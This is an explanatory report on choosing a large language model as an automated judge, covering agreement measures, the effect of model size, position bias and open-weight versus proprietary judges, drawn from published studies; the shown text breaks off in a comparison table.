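# Choosing an LLM judge: model size, open or proprietary weights, and the cost of running one locally

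## How an LLM judge works and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares texts, usually the outputs of other language models, in place of a human rater. Developers use judges to choose between versions of a product, and researchers use them to score test sets whose questions have no single right answer. Human rating is slow and costs money. Older automatic measures are cheap, but they count the words an output shares with a reference answer, and two good answers to an open question may share very few.

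Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method and were the first to test it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics, and collected answers from six chat models. Fifty-eight people, most of them graduate students, chose the better of two answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4's choices matched people's in 85% of votes, while people's choices matched each other's in 81%. Other groups were trying the idea at about the same time. These two figures became the standard argument for it, although people usually read them with too little care.

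### What a judge receives and returns

Most judges are general-purpose models given a suitable prompt. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference, and returns a result, an explanation and sometimes feedback for improving the item. In practice, the prompt is a page of plain English. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt contains the user's question and two answers labelled A and B. The judge must compare the answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, without favouring one for its position or length, then give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. A program extracts the verdict. Users can adapt the judge to a new task by rewriting the prompt.

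That prompt produces a pairwise judgment, in which the judge chooses the better of two responses. Pairwise judging suits differences too small for a grading scale to capture, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Six systems make 15 pairs per question, and twenty make 190. Pairwise judging is also subject to position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only when the same answer won both times, which doubles the number of calls.

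A pointwise judgment grades one response on its own, for example from 1 to 10 or as "correct" or "incorrect". The number of judgments grows only in proportion to the number of responses. However, grades can drift when the judge model changes, and two responses of slightly different quality often get the same grade. Comparing grades can produce pairwise results, but Li and colleagues warn that a judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4, yet prefer the second when comparing them side by side. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4's pairwise and pointwise verdicts matched on 97% of first-turn votes when both picked a winner, but on only 70% when ties were included.

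Either format can include a reference answer, which is a known correct answer shown to the judge beside the response. The judge then only has to check whether the response matches the reference, instead of working out whether it is right. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten mathematics questions, showing the two responses to each in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings with the standard prompt, and in 3 of 20 with a reference. GPT-4 had produced the references itself without seeing the responses, so it could often solve the problems but had been misled by the wrong answers in the prompt. Problems that the judge cannot solve at all are harder to grade.

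### Size, openness and stored knowledge

The choice of a judge depends mainly on the underlying model's size, openness and stored knowledge. Size is the number of parameters, the numerical weights a model learns in training, and ranges among open models from about a hundred million to more than a trillion. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, whereas a proprietary model is available only through its owner's service. Stored knowledge consists of the facts a model learned in training and can use without looking anything up.

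Published comparisons seldom show clearly how much each of these contributes to good judging, partly because companies keep details of their models secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose about their main models and found that the average had fallen from 58 points out of 100 to 40 in a year. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself. The relevant indicator combines size with architecture and other basic facts, so a zero does not prove that a company keeps its model's size secret, though companies generally do so for the leading proprietary models. A chart of judging quality against size therefore tends to lack the models that most people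 would compare the others with.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate the undisclosed sizes of proprietary models from how much they know. Li put about 1,300 factual questions, from the well known to the very obscure, to 93 open-weight models of known size. The share of correct answers rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size (R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit), by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Li's fitted line can be used to estimate a proprietary model's size from its score, but only very roughly. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is 2.2 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion.

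If larger models nearly always know more, a larger judge's better record may come from its knowledge, from its skill at weighing an argument or following a rubric, or from both. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through only some of its parameters, so its size can mean either the total number of parameters or the number active for each token. Li found that the total predicted such a model's knowledge better than the active number did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

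Comparing models of different ages helps a little. Newer models reason better than older ones of the same size, but Li found no measurable improvement in factual recall between older and newer models after accounting for size, across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A recent small model may therefore apply a rubric as well as an old large one but know fewer facts. Reference answers help more because they supply the fact, so the judge only has to compare the response with it.

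### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which the judge and a person give the same label:

pₒ = items with matching labels / all items

Its weakness is that two raters who never read the answers would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each label, we multiply the share of items the person gave that label by the share the judge gave it, and pₑ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

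Suppose people and a judge mark the same 1,000 answers as follows.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| People: incorrect | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

They agree on 780 + 120 = 900 answers, or 90%. Chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.716, or 71.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), about 0.65. By convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect", according to the Landis and Koch scale reprinted in *LAMUS* (2026), a study of legal texts. A program that marked every answer correct would reach 80% agreement here but a kappa of zero.

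The judge marks 86% of the answers as correct, while people put the figure at 80%. That 6-point error may matter most to the person who commissioned the test, but it can't be seen from the 90% agreement or the kappa of 0.65. The score is too high because the judge passed 80 wrong answers and failed only 20 right ones, a difference of 60 in 1,000 answers. If the same 100 errors had been split evenly, agreement would still be 90% and the score would be exactly right. A sample of human labels can be used to correct the score. That correction doesn't help if the judge's job is to filter out bad answers one at a time, because it still passes 80 of the 200 wrong answers, or 40%.

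Scott's pi has the same form as kappa but computes chance from the two raters' pooled label rates. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched from kappa to pi in *Judging the Judges*. They objected that kappa calculates chance from each rater's own label rates, although a difference in those rates, such as a lenient judge would produce, is part of what one wants to detect. In the example the switch changes almost nothing (pi is also 0.65), and the two measures differ noticeably only when the judge and the people use the labels at very different rates. Choosing between pi and kappa matters much less than using either one instead of percent agreement alone. Llama-3 8B, one of the judges tested in the paper, had percent agreement well above 80% but a pi of 0.59. Some judges with more than 90% agreement still gave scores over 10 points away from the human ones.

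Chance-corrected agreement can be misleadingly low when nearly every item has the same label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of annotations, yet their kappa was 0.067. Almost everything they looked at was correct, so the agreement expected by chance was very high. The low kappa does not mean that the experts were guessing. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected measures for this reason. Reporting the underlying counts as well, as in the table above, is even better.

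Two agreement figures are comparable only if both treat ties the same way. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found kappa 34 to 41 points below percent agreement for every one of them. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance does not explain the whole gap, because with two evenly used labels chance agreement is 50%, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, since their percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie and their kappa appears to include them. The original MT-Bench figures are consistent with this explanation. With ties counted, GPT-4's agreement with people on first-turn answers was 66%, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third.

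For numerical grades, researchers often use Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's grades and people's grades fit a straight line. It ignores constant differences, so a judge that graded every response one point too high would still get a perfect 1. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead uses Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Some versions of alpha and kappa also count a three-point disagreement more heavily than a one-point disagreement, so they suit a five-point scale better.

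Rank correlation over systems is a coarser measure than agreement on individual grades. It shows only whether the judge puts the competing models in the same order as people do. To compute it, one averages each system's grades from the judge and from people, ranks the systems by each average, and correlates the two rankings. A judge can grade poorly and still score well on this measure. Thakur and colleagues had judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. Mistral 7B, a small model, had a pi of only 0.66 but a rank correlation of 0.98, and a crude program that looked for the reference answer inside the response had a pi of 0.64 and a rank correlation of 0.99. Their errors were consistent enough to leave the order largely intact. However, the nine models ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and a judge that can rank such different models may fail to rank two versions of the same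 product correctly.

### Why agreement between people sets the scale

A judge's agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same items. On the trivia questions, individual raters matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so 85% would be a bad result for a judge. On MT-Bench, 85% is higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Recent studies usually report both figures. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators check whether chatbot responses broke given rules. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts label 135 submissions, partly for validity.

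| Source | Measure | Judge with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, first turn, no ties | percent agreement | 85% | 81% |
| Zheng and colleagues, first turn, with ties | percent agreement | 66% | 63% |
| Thakur and colleagues, best judge | Scott's pi | about 0.88 | 0.96 (each person with the majority) |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, validity | Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

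A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because individual raters sometimes depart from the majority view. Suppose every rater gives the majority's verdict with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 81% when q is about 0.89. A judge that always gave the majority's verdict would match a randomly chosen rater 89% of the time. Some pairs are surely harder to call than others, which puts the best attainable figure somewhere between 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% was therefore near the limit, and even a much better judge could hardly have scored higher on those labels.

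Noisy labels can also make a judge look better than it is. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) took a test set in which five people had labelled whether one sentence follows from another, and had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet label the same items. Over the whole set, the model's Krippendorff's alpha against the majority label was 0.72, compared with 0.70 among people. On items where fewer than four of the five people gave the same label, people's alpha was 0.04 and the model's was 0.37. Where all five agreed, people's alpha was 1 by definition, and the model's was 0.83. Disagreement among the raters can't explain that shortfall. A judge that matches "human-level agreement" on a contentious set may therefore still be getting clear cases wrong, and checking the unanimous items separately is an easy way to find out.

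Agreement also depends on the items being judged, so a figure measured on one set carries over only to similar items. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two models widened. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on a set of medical concepts and 0.24 on perturbed versions.

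### Preference labels and correctness labels

MT-Bench labels record which of two responses a person preferred. Other test sets, such as JudgeBench, use pairs in which one response is objectively correct. Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on both test sets. The judges' kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where it picked the correct response 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

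Some of the bunching occurs because people disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match their labels. The two tasks also require different abilities. A person comparing two replies to a request for a travel post responds to tone, structure and detail, which a modest model can detect from the text. Deciding which of two confident derivations contains the mistake requires the judge to follow the reasoning or know the result. A small judge's agreement with people's preferences is therefore weak evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones, and someone choosing a judge to check facts or code should give little weight to its MT-Bench score.

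## Choosing a size: what more parameters buy

Some of the best early evidence for using a large judge came from a trivia test that Thakur and colleagues ran in 2024. Judges marked nine models' answers to 400 questions and could see the reference answers. Only Llama-3 70B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo came close to the human raters' level of agreement, with a Scott's pi of 0.87 or 0.88 against the humans' 0.96. Llama-3.1 8B reached 0.77.

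Size was an unreliable guide even among these older models. Llama-2 70B had a pi of 0.69, lower than Llama-2 13B (0.74) and lower than Llama-3.1 8B, which was a year newer and about a ninth of its size. The test is useful now mainly because it raises the question of how Mistral 7B could mark so poorly and still rank the nine models almost as people did. Its rank correlation with people's ranking was 0.98, about the same as swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect order of nine (0.983).

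### How a judge can mark badly and rank well

Thakur and colleagues summed up each judge's behaviour in two numbers. P꜀ is the probability that the judge marks an answer as a person would, and P₊ is the probability that it says "correct" in the remaining cases, so a high P₊ means a lenient judge. If people would pass a share s of a model's answers, the judge passes

s′ = P꜀ × s + (1 − P꜀) × P₊

For Mistral 7B, P꜀ was 0.70 and P₊ was 0.87, which gives s′ = 0.70s + 0.26. A model with a true score of 60% therefore gets 68%, and one with a true score of 80% gets 82%. The weaker model's score is inflated more, but the stronger model still scores higher. Any judge whose errors follow this pattern will preserve the order, however lenient it is.

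However, the gaps between models do shrink. Two models that are 2 points apart (eight answers in 400) end up 1.4 points apart (five to six answers), and chance can easily reverse so small a lead. The formula also assumes that the judge errs in the same way on every model's answers. Gemma 2B, the smallest judge in the test, scored some models higher than people did and others much lower, and errors like that can move a model up or down the ranking. Anyone who wants the actual scores rather than a rough ranking needs a more accurate judge.

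### The Qwen3.5 ladder

Comparing judges from different companies mixes up the effect of size with the effects of training data, training methods and age. A size ladder avoids most of this because its models belong to one family and generation and differ mainly in size. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 open-weight models choose the better response in each pair. Seven of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, form a size ladder. The table shows how often each of the seven matched the dataset's label on 11,765 test pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of total size since the row above.

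| Judge | Active parameters | Accuracy | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8B | 47.9% | |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 59.3% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 63.8% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 66.7% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 70.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 10B | 69.0% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 17B | 69.1% | 0.1 |

Sampling error on this many pairs is about 0.8 points either way, so the fall after 27B is probably not chance. It may still be partly an artefact, because before the comparison Cao and colleagues screened the collection using judgments that Qwen3.5-27B gave consistently in both presentation orders. This may favour that model over the other Qwen models. But the screening can't fully explain the fall, because Google's Gemma-4-31B wasn't used in the screening and also beat the two larger Qwen models, scoring 71.6%.

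The mixture-of-experts design of the larger models is another likely cause. Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-397B have only 10 and 17 billion active parameters, whereas all 27 billion are active in the 27B model. Among the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion active parameters, scores rise with the active count, from 66.7% at 9 billion to 69.0% at 10 billion, 69.1% at 17 billion and 70.8% at 27 billion. Meta's two Llama 4 models fit this explanation. They have 109 and 400 billion parameters in total, but both have 17 billion active, and they got similar scores of 66.9% and 67.5%.

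Total size still matters somewhat. A Gemma-4 model with 26 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, reached 69.2%, far above Qwen3.5-4B, although the two come from different families. Li's finding that stored knowledge follows total size more closely than active size may explain the mixed results. Most of these pairs probably require careful reading more than rare facts, so a mixture-of-experts model's extra storage helps it as a judge less than its total size would suggest.

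The very largest models scored little or no better than Gemma-4-31B. Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is about 90 times as large, had the best score of all 21 judges at 72.7%, about one point higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.7 trillion, scored 69.8%. Gemma-4-31B also scored 4.4 points above Gemma-3-27B (67.2%), a model of nearly the same size from the previous generation. That gain is slightly larger than the one Qwen3.5 made by tripling in size from 9B to 27B.

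### What a few points of accuracy are worth

Four points sounds like a small return on a model three times as large. Whether it is depends on what the judge is for. Suppose the judge compares systems X and Y and picks the right winner with probability a, whichever system produced it. If X truly wins a share w of the pairs, the judge reports

w′ = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

This result is only 2a − 1 times as far from 50% as the true win rate. The factor is 0.42 for Qwen3.5-27B, 0.33 for the 9B model and 0.19 for the 2B model. If X truly wins 60% of the time, the measured win rates are about 54.2%, 53.3% and 51.9%, respectively.

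A developer can compensate for a weaker judge by using more pairs. The number of pairs needed to tell a given lead from a tie is inversely proportional to the square of the factor, so the 9B model needs about 1.5 times as many as the 27B model, the 4B model 2.3 times as many and the 2B model five times as many, while Kimi-K3 needs about 16% fewer. Random errors in the labels change these ratios little, because they shrink every judge's factor in the same proportion. By this estimate, a 9B judge is the cheaper way to compare two systems if it costs less than about two thirds as much per pair as the 27B judge, although the developer also has to generate the extra responses.

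The argument works only for averages and only for random errors. If the small judge favours longer answers and system X writes longer answers, more pairs will make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Extra pairs also don't help when the judge has to accept or reject individual responses, because each verdict is used on its own.

### Gains depend on the task

The 17 datasets in *JudgeProfile* don't all measure the same thing, so an average across them hides large differences. Nine use human preferences as labels, two use the preferences of other AI models, and six use labels that came with a benchmark, many based on correctness or following instructions.

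| Judge | JudgeBench (benchmark) | PPE Best-of-K (benchmark) | Arena (human) | SHP (human) | Nectar (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.1% | 50.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.5% | 53.4% | 51.6% | 55.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% | 67.0% | 63.6% | 54.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.5% | 73.7% | 61.4% | 58.6% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.3% | 74.3% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 61.9% |
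| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3% | 76.7% | 61.3% | 58.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.7% | 75.8% | 61.7% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 80.9% | 64.0% | 59.6% | 60.5% |

Between 2B and 27B parameters, accuracy rose by 32 points on JudgeBench and by 3 on SHP. On the Arena votes, which come from people comparing chatbots, no model above 4B improved the score by more than 2 points. Disagreement among people limits any judge's score on such votes. Judges can score higher on the benchmark sets, where Kimi-K3 beat Qwen3.5-27B by 6.6 points on PPE Best-of-K and by 5.2 on JudgeBench, although the JudgeBench figure is based on only 154 pairs.

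Nectar shows the opposite pattern, with the 2B model scoring higher than every larger model in the table. Its labels tend to favour longer responses. Always choosing the wordier response would match them 79% of the time, counting only the pairs in which judges consistently found one response wordier. None of the 21 judges did as well. On PPE Best-of-K, the same rule would match only 27% of the labels. A larger model's lower score on Nectar may therefore mean that length sways it less, which most people would want in a judge.

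Some low scores probably have more to do with how ties and unreadable verdicts were counted than with the model's judgment. On a set of summaries, Qwen3.5-4B matched only 33.7% of the labels, far below the 50% expected from picking winners at random. Judges could declare a tie, but every test pair had a winner, so ties counted as errors, as did verdicts the program couldn't read. This may also explain why Qwen3.5-2B scored 65.0% on the MT-Bench votes while the 397B model scored 51.3%. When a larger judge scores lower than a smaller one, counting the ties and unreadable verdicts can show whether they account for the difference.

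Larger size helps even less in an older series of models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B, 14B and 32B on four datasets. LLMBar contains 419 adversarial pairs designed to mislead judges. PandaLM and Chatbot Arena contain ordinary preferences, and the fourth dataset contains 200 graded answers to technical questions. The ranges are 95% intervals.

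| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% (41.6 to 51.1) | 67.8% (63.2 to 72.1) | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 77.9% (75.1 to 80.5) | 76.9% (74.0 to 79.5) | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% (60.4 to 64.6) | 68.8% (66.7 to 70.8) | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Technical answers | 59.5% (52.6 to 66.1) | 53.0% (46.1 to 59.8) | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

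On PandaLM and the technical answers, the 32B model scored below the 1.7B model, despite being nearly 19 times as large. The intervals overlap so much that this is not evidence of a real decline, but there is no sign of a gain either.

Yang and colleagues also compared each model with the next one up. They ran 18 tests, half of them on successive versions of a different model, MiniMax. With that many tests, some will look significant by luck, so they applied the Holm correction, which holds the chance of any false positive across all the tests to 5%. Only the step from 1.7B to 4B remained significant, both on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%, and on Chatbot Arena. The later steps may still have brought small gains, which are easy to miss with only 419 pairs. On LLMBar, accuracy rose by another 6 points between 4B and 32B.

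The comparison with GLM-5.1, in the last column of the table, matters more to someone choosing a judge. That model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat Qwen3-32B by 22 points on LLMBar, about the same as the gain from the smallest Qwen3 model in the table to the largest. On PandaLM, larger Qwen3 models did no better than smaller ones, but a better judge could still score higher. Someone whose 4B judge disappoints may do better to try another family, or a newer generation, than a larger model from the same series.

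### Grading against a reference answer

In those tests, the judge mostly picks the better of two responses. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) covers pointwise grading, with a reference answer for comparison. Three experts graded each of 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, and 54 models did the same. The experts' average Cohen's kappa with each other was 0.801. The table shows each model's average kappa with the experts, for model families tested at several sizes.

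| Family | Smaller | Middle | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.560 | 12B: 0.686 | 27B: 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532 | 32B: 0.753 | 72B: 0.785 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.730 | 70B: 0.798 | 405B: 0.790 |
| gpt-oss | 20B: 0.765 | | 120B: 0.756 |
| Llama 4 | 109B: 0.768 | | 400B: 0.712 |

Gains were large up to about 30 billion parameters and small or negative above 70 billion. Gemma 3 27B and Llama-3 70B (0.811) did better than Llama 3.1 405B. Only Mixtral-8x22B, with about 141 billion parameters, ranked above them, at 0.813. Differences of about 0.01 are too small to rank these judges, but the models above 200 billion clearly had no advantage. Small models varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen2.5-7B by 0.2 at almost the same size, and Llama 3.2 1B, at 0.005, agreed with people no more than chance would predict.

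Mixtral-8x22B also wrote some of the answers, and the rest came from Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.1 70B and a Llama-based model from Nvidia. The judges at the top of the list therefore include one that graded its own answers and several that graded answers from closely related models. If a judge gave its own family higher marks than people did, its kappa would usually fall, because people graded the same answers without that bias. But a judge might also grade answers in a familiar style more accurately, which would raise its kappa on these answers but not on others.

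The results give this worry limited support. Gemma 3 27B came within 0.001 of first place although no Gemma model wrote any of the answers. Nvidia's Llama-based model did write some, but scored only 0.756 as a judge. The family connection can't explain why mid-sized judges did so well. It could still have moved Mixtral or a Llama model up a few places, and comparing each judge's kappa on its own family's answers with its kappa on the others would show whether it did. Until someone makes that comparison, the ranking is better evidence for choosing a size than for choosing among the top few models.

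### Position bias and repeatability

Average accuracy doesn't show what kinds of errors a judge makes, and the smallest models tend to favor whichever response comes second. Cao and colleagues also asked each judge which response had more of a given quality, such as clarity or detail, then asked again with the order reversed. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B chose the second response about 80% of the time. They gave a clear answer that held in both orders in only 17% and 11% of comparisons, compared with 27% to 64% for the other 19 judges. Judging in both orders would expose these errors but leave few usable verdicts.

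Yang and colleagues found the same tendency on LLMBar. When they swapped the order of the responses, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Adding meaningless padding to a response also swayed Qwen3-1.7B far more, with a bias score of 0.55 against about 0.13. MiniMax and Qwen3 differ in much more than size, so these gaps can't be attributed to size alone. Across all eight judges, however, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.96), plausibly because a judge that can tell which response is better relies less on position. Even MiniMax-M2.7, the most accurate judge on PandaLM, changed its verdict 14.7% of the time, so a larger judge still needs to see each pair in both orders.

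Small judges also handle long instructions less well. Thakur and colleagues tried prompts from 45 to 301 tokens long, and only their three best judges benefited from the added guidance. The others agreed less with people as the prompt grew. A detailed rubric that helps a 70B judge may reduce an 8B judge's agreement with people.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges gave the same verdicts on 880 items when only the wording of the instruction changed, for example from "factually correct" to "accurate". Each judge also received the identical prompt twice, because a model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. The table below shows the results for Qwen3 models of different sizes. In each cell, the first figure is agreement on the identical prompt and the second is agreement after rewording.

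| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | 91%, 85% | 93%, 89% | 100%, 95% |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 91%, 87% | 96%, 93% | 99%, 95% |
| Which response is better? | 83%, 77% | 91%, 87% | 100%, 95% |
| How coherent is the summary, from 1 to 5? | 73%, 56% | 78%, 58% | 98%, 70% |

Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that size does not predict stability within the family. They used "stability" to refer to how much agreement is lost to rewording alone, which is roughly the gap between the two figures. That gap shows no steady trend with size, and on relevance it was smallest for the 14B model. They did not interpret the gap where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because an erratic judge has less agreement left to lose.

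The second figure is more useful to someone running an evaluation, and it rises with size on all four tasks. The larger Qwen3 models repeated themselves much more reliably, partly because fewer of their outputs were malformed. On the preference task, 11% of the 8B model's outputs were malformed, against 6% for the 14B model and none for the 32B model. Other families don't follow the pattern. Llama 3 8B agreed with itself at least 98% of the time on every task, while the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so only 74% of the time on coherence. Repeatability depends so much on the particular model that it is worth sending a few hundred prompts twice before choosing one.

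### Which size to try first

The ladders support starting with a recent model of about 27 to 31 billion parameters. Below 4 billion, accuracy falls steeply and position bias can dominate the verdicts. Models of 4 to 9 billion are reasonable for comparing clearly different systems over many items, and adapting them to the task can recover some of the lost accuracy. Above about 30 billion, the gains are small and uneven, and there may be none for predicting people's preferences. A much larger judge is most likely to be worth its cost when the labels depend on correctness, as Kimi-K3's lead on PPE Best-of-K suggests. Even then, adding a hundred billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts model may help less than switching to a newer model of the same size.

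## Choosing between open-weight and proprietary judges

The size ladders include only open-weight models, so they can't show how open-weight judges compare with proprietary ones in accuracy. Several studies have compared both kinds of judge against the same human labels, and the accuracy gap they found depends heavily on the task.

### Small gaps in 2024 and 2025

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues had 11 models repeat the work of human annotators on 20 datasets. The collection, JUDGE-BENCH, has more than 70,000 items, with annotations for properties such as grammar, toxicity and translation quality. It is unrelated to JudgeBench, the set of pairs in which one response is objectively correct. The table shows the six models that gave a valid answer at least 98% of the time, using kappa for category labels and Spearman's rank correlation for grades.

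| Judge | Weights | Average kappa | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | open | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | open | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 | proprietary | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | open | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Command R+ | open | 0.10 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o tied with Llama-3.1-70B on labels and scored 0.06 higher than the best open model on grades. Google's Gemini 1.5, the other proprietary model, did no better than the larger Mixtral. The averages are low partly because every model failed on some datasets, such as one on medical safety, where all the kappas were close to zero.

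Results varied far more between datasets than between the leading models. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.58 and Mixtral-8x22B had 0.20. When judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, the smaller Mixtral reached 0.55 and GPT-4o 0.34. So a lead of a few hundredths in average kappa is a poor guide to which judge will do better on a particular task.

A study of search results found a similar pattern. UMBRELA is a prompt that asks a model to grade how well a passage answers a query, from 0 to 3. Its developers used it with GPT-4o. Farzi and Dietz (*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, 2025) ran it on four open-weight models and compared the grades with those of human assessors at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking of 35 search systems and the human ranking. Tau is the share of pairs of systems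 that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Judge | Kappa, 2019 | Kappa, 2020 | Kappa, 2023 | Tau, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.361 | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.360 | 0.358 | 0.262 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.946 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.187 | 0.931 |
| FLAN-T5-large (0.8B) | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.868 |

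DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o on two of the three test sets and scored slightly lower on the third. Farzi and Dietz took GPT-4o's figures from the original study instead of rerunning the model, so small differences mean little. Llama-3.3-70B scored about 0.08 to 0.10 lower, and the smaller models scored lower still. For ranking search systems alone, an open judge worked as well as GPT-4o. Despite its lower scores, Llama-3.3-70B produced the best ranking for 2023, with about 97% of pairs of systems in the right order.

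### Twenty-one judges on three test sets

By spring 2026, open-weight judges had almost caught up with proprietary ones on preferences, but the best proprietary models were clearly ahead on correctness. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on the MT-Bench preferences, 350 JudgeBench pairs and RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs that each contain a better and a worse response. The table is sorted by JudgeBench kappa. Position bias is how far the first response's share of wins was from 0.5 when each judge saw the MT-Bench pairs in both orders, so 0 means no bias.

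| Judge | Weights | Released | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | proprietary | Feb 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | Feb 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | proprietary | Feb 2026 | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.871 | 0.015 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | Jan 2026 | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 | 0.004 |
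| MiniMax M2.7 | open | Mar 2026 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.020 |
| GPT-oss 120B | open | Aug 2025 | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 | 0.037 |
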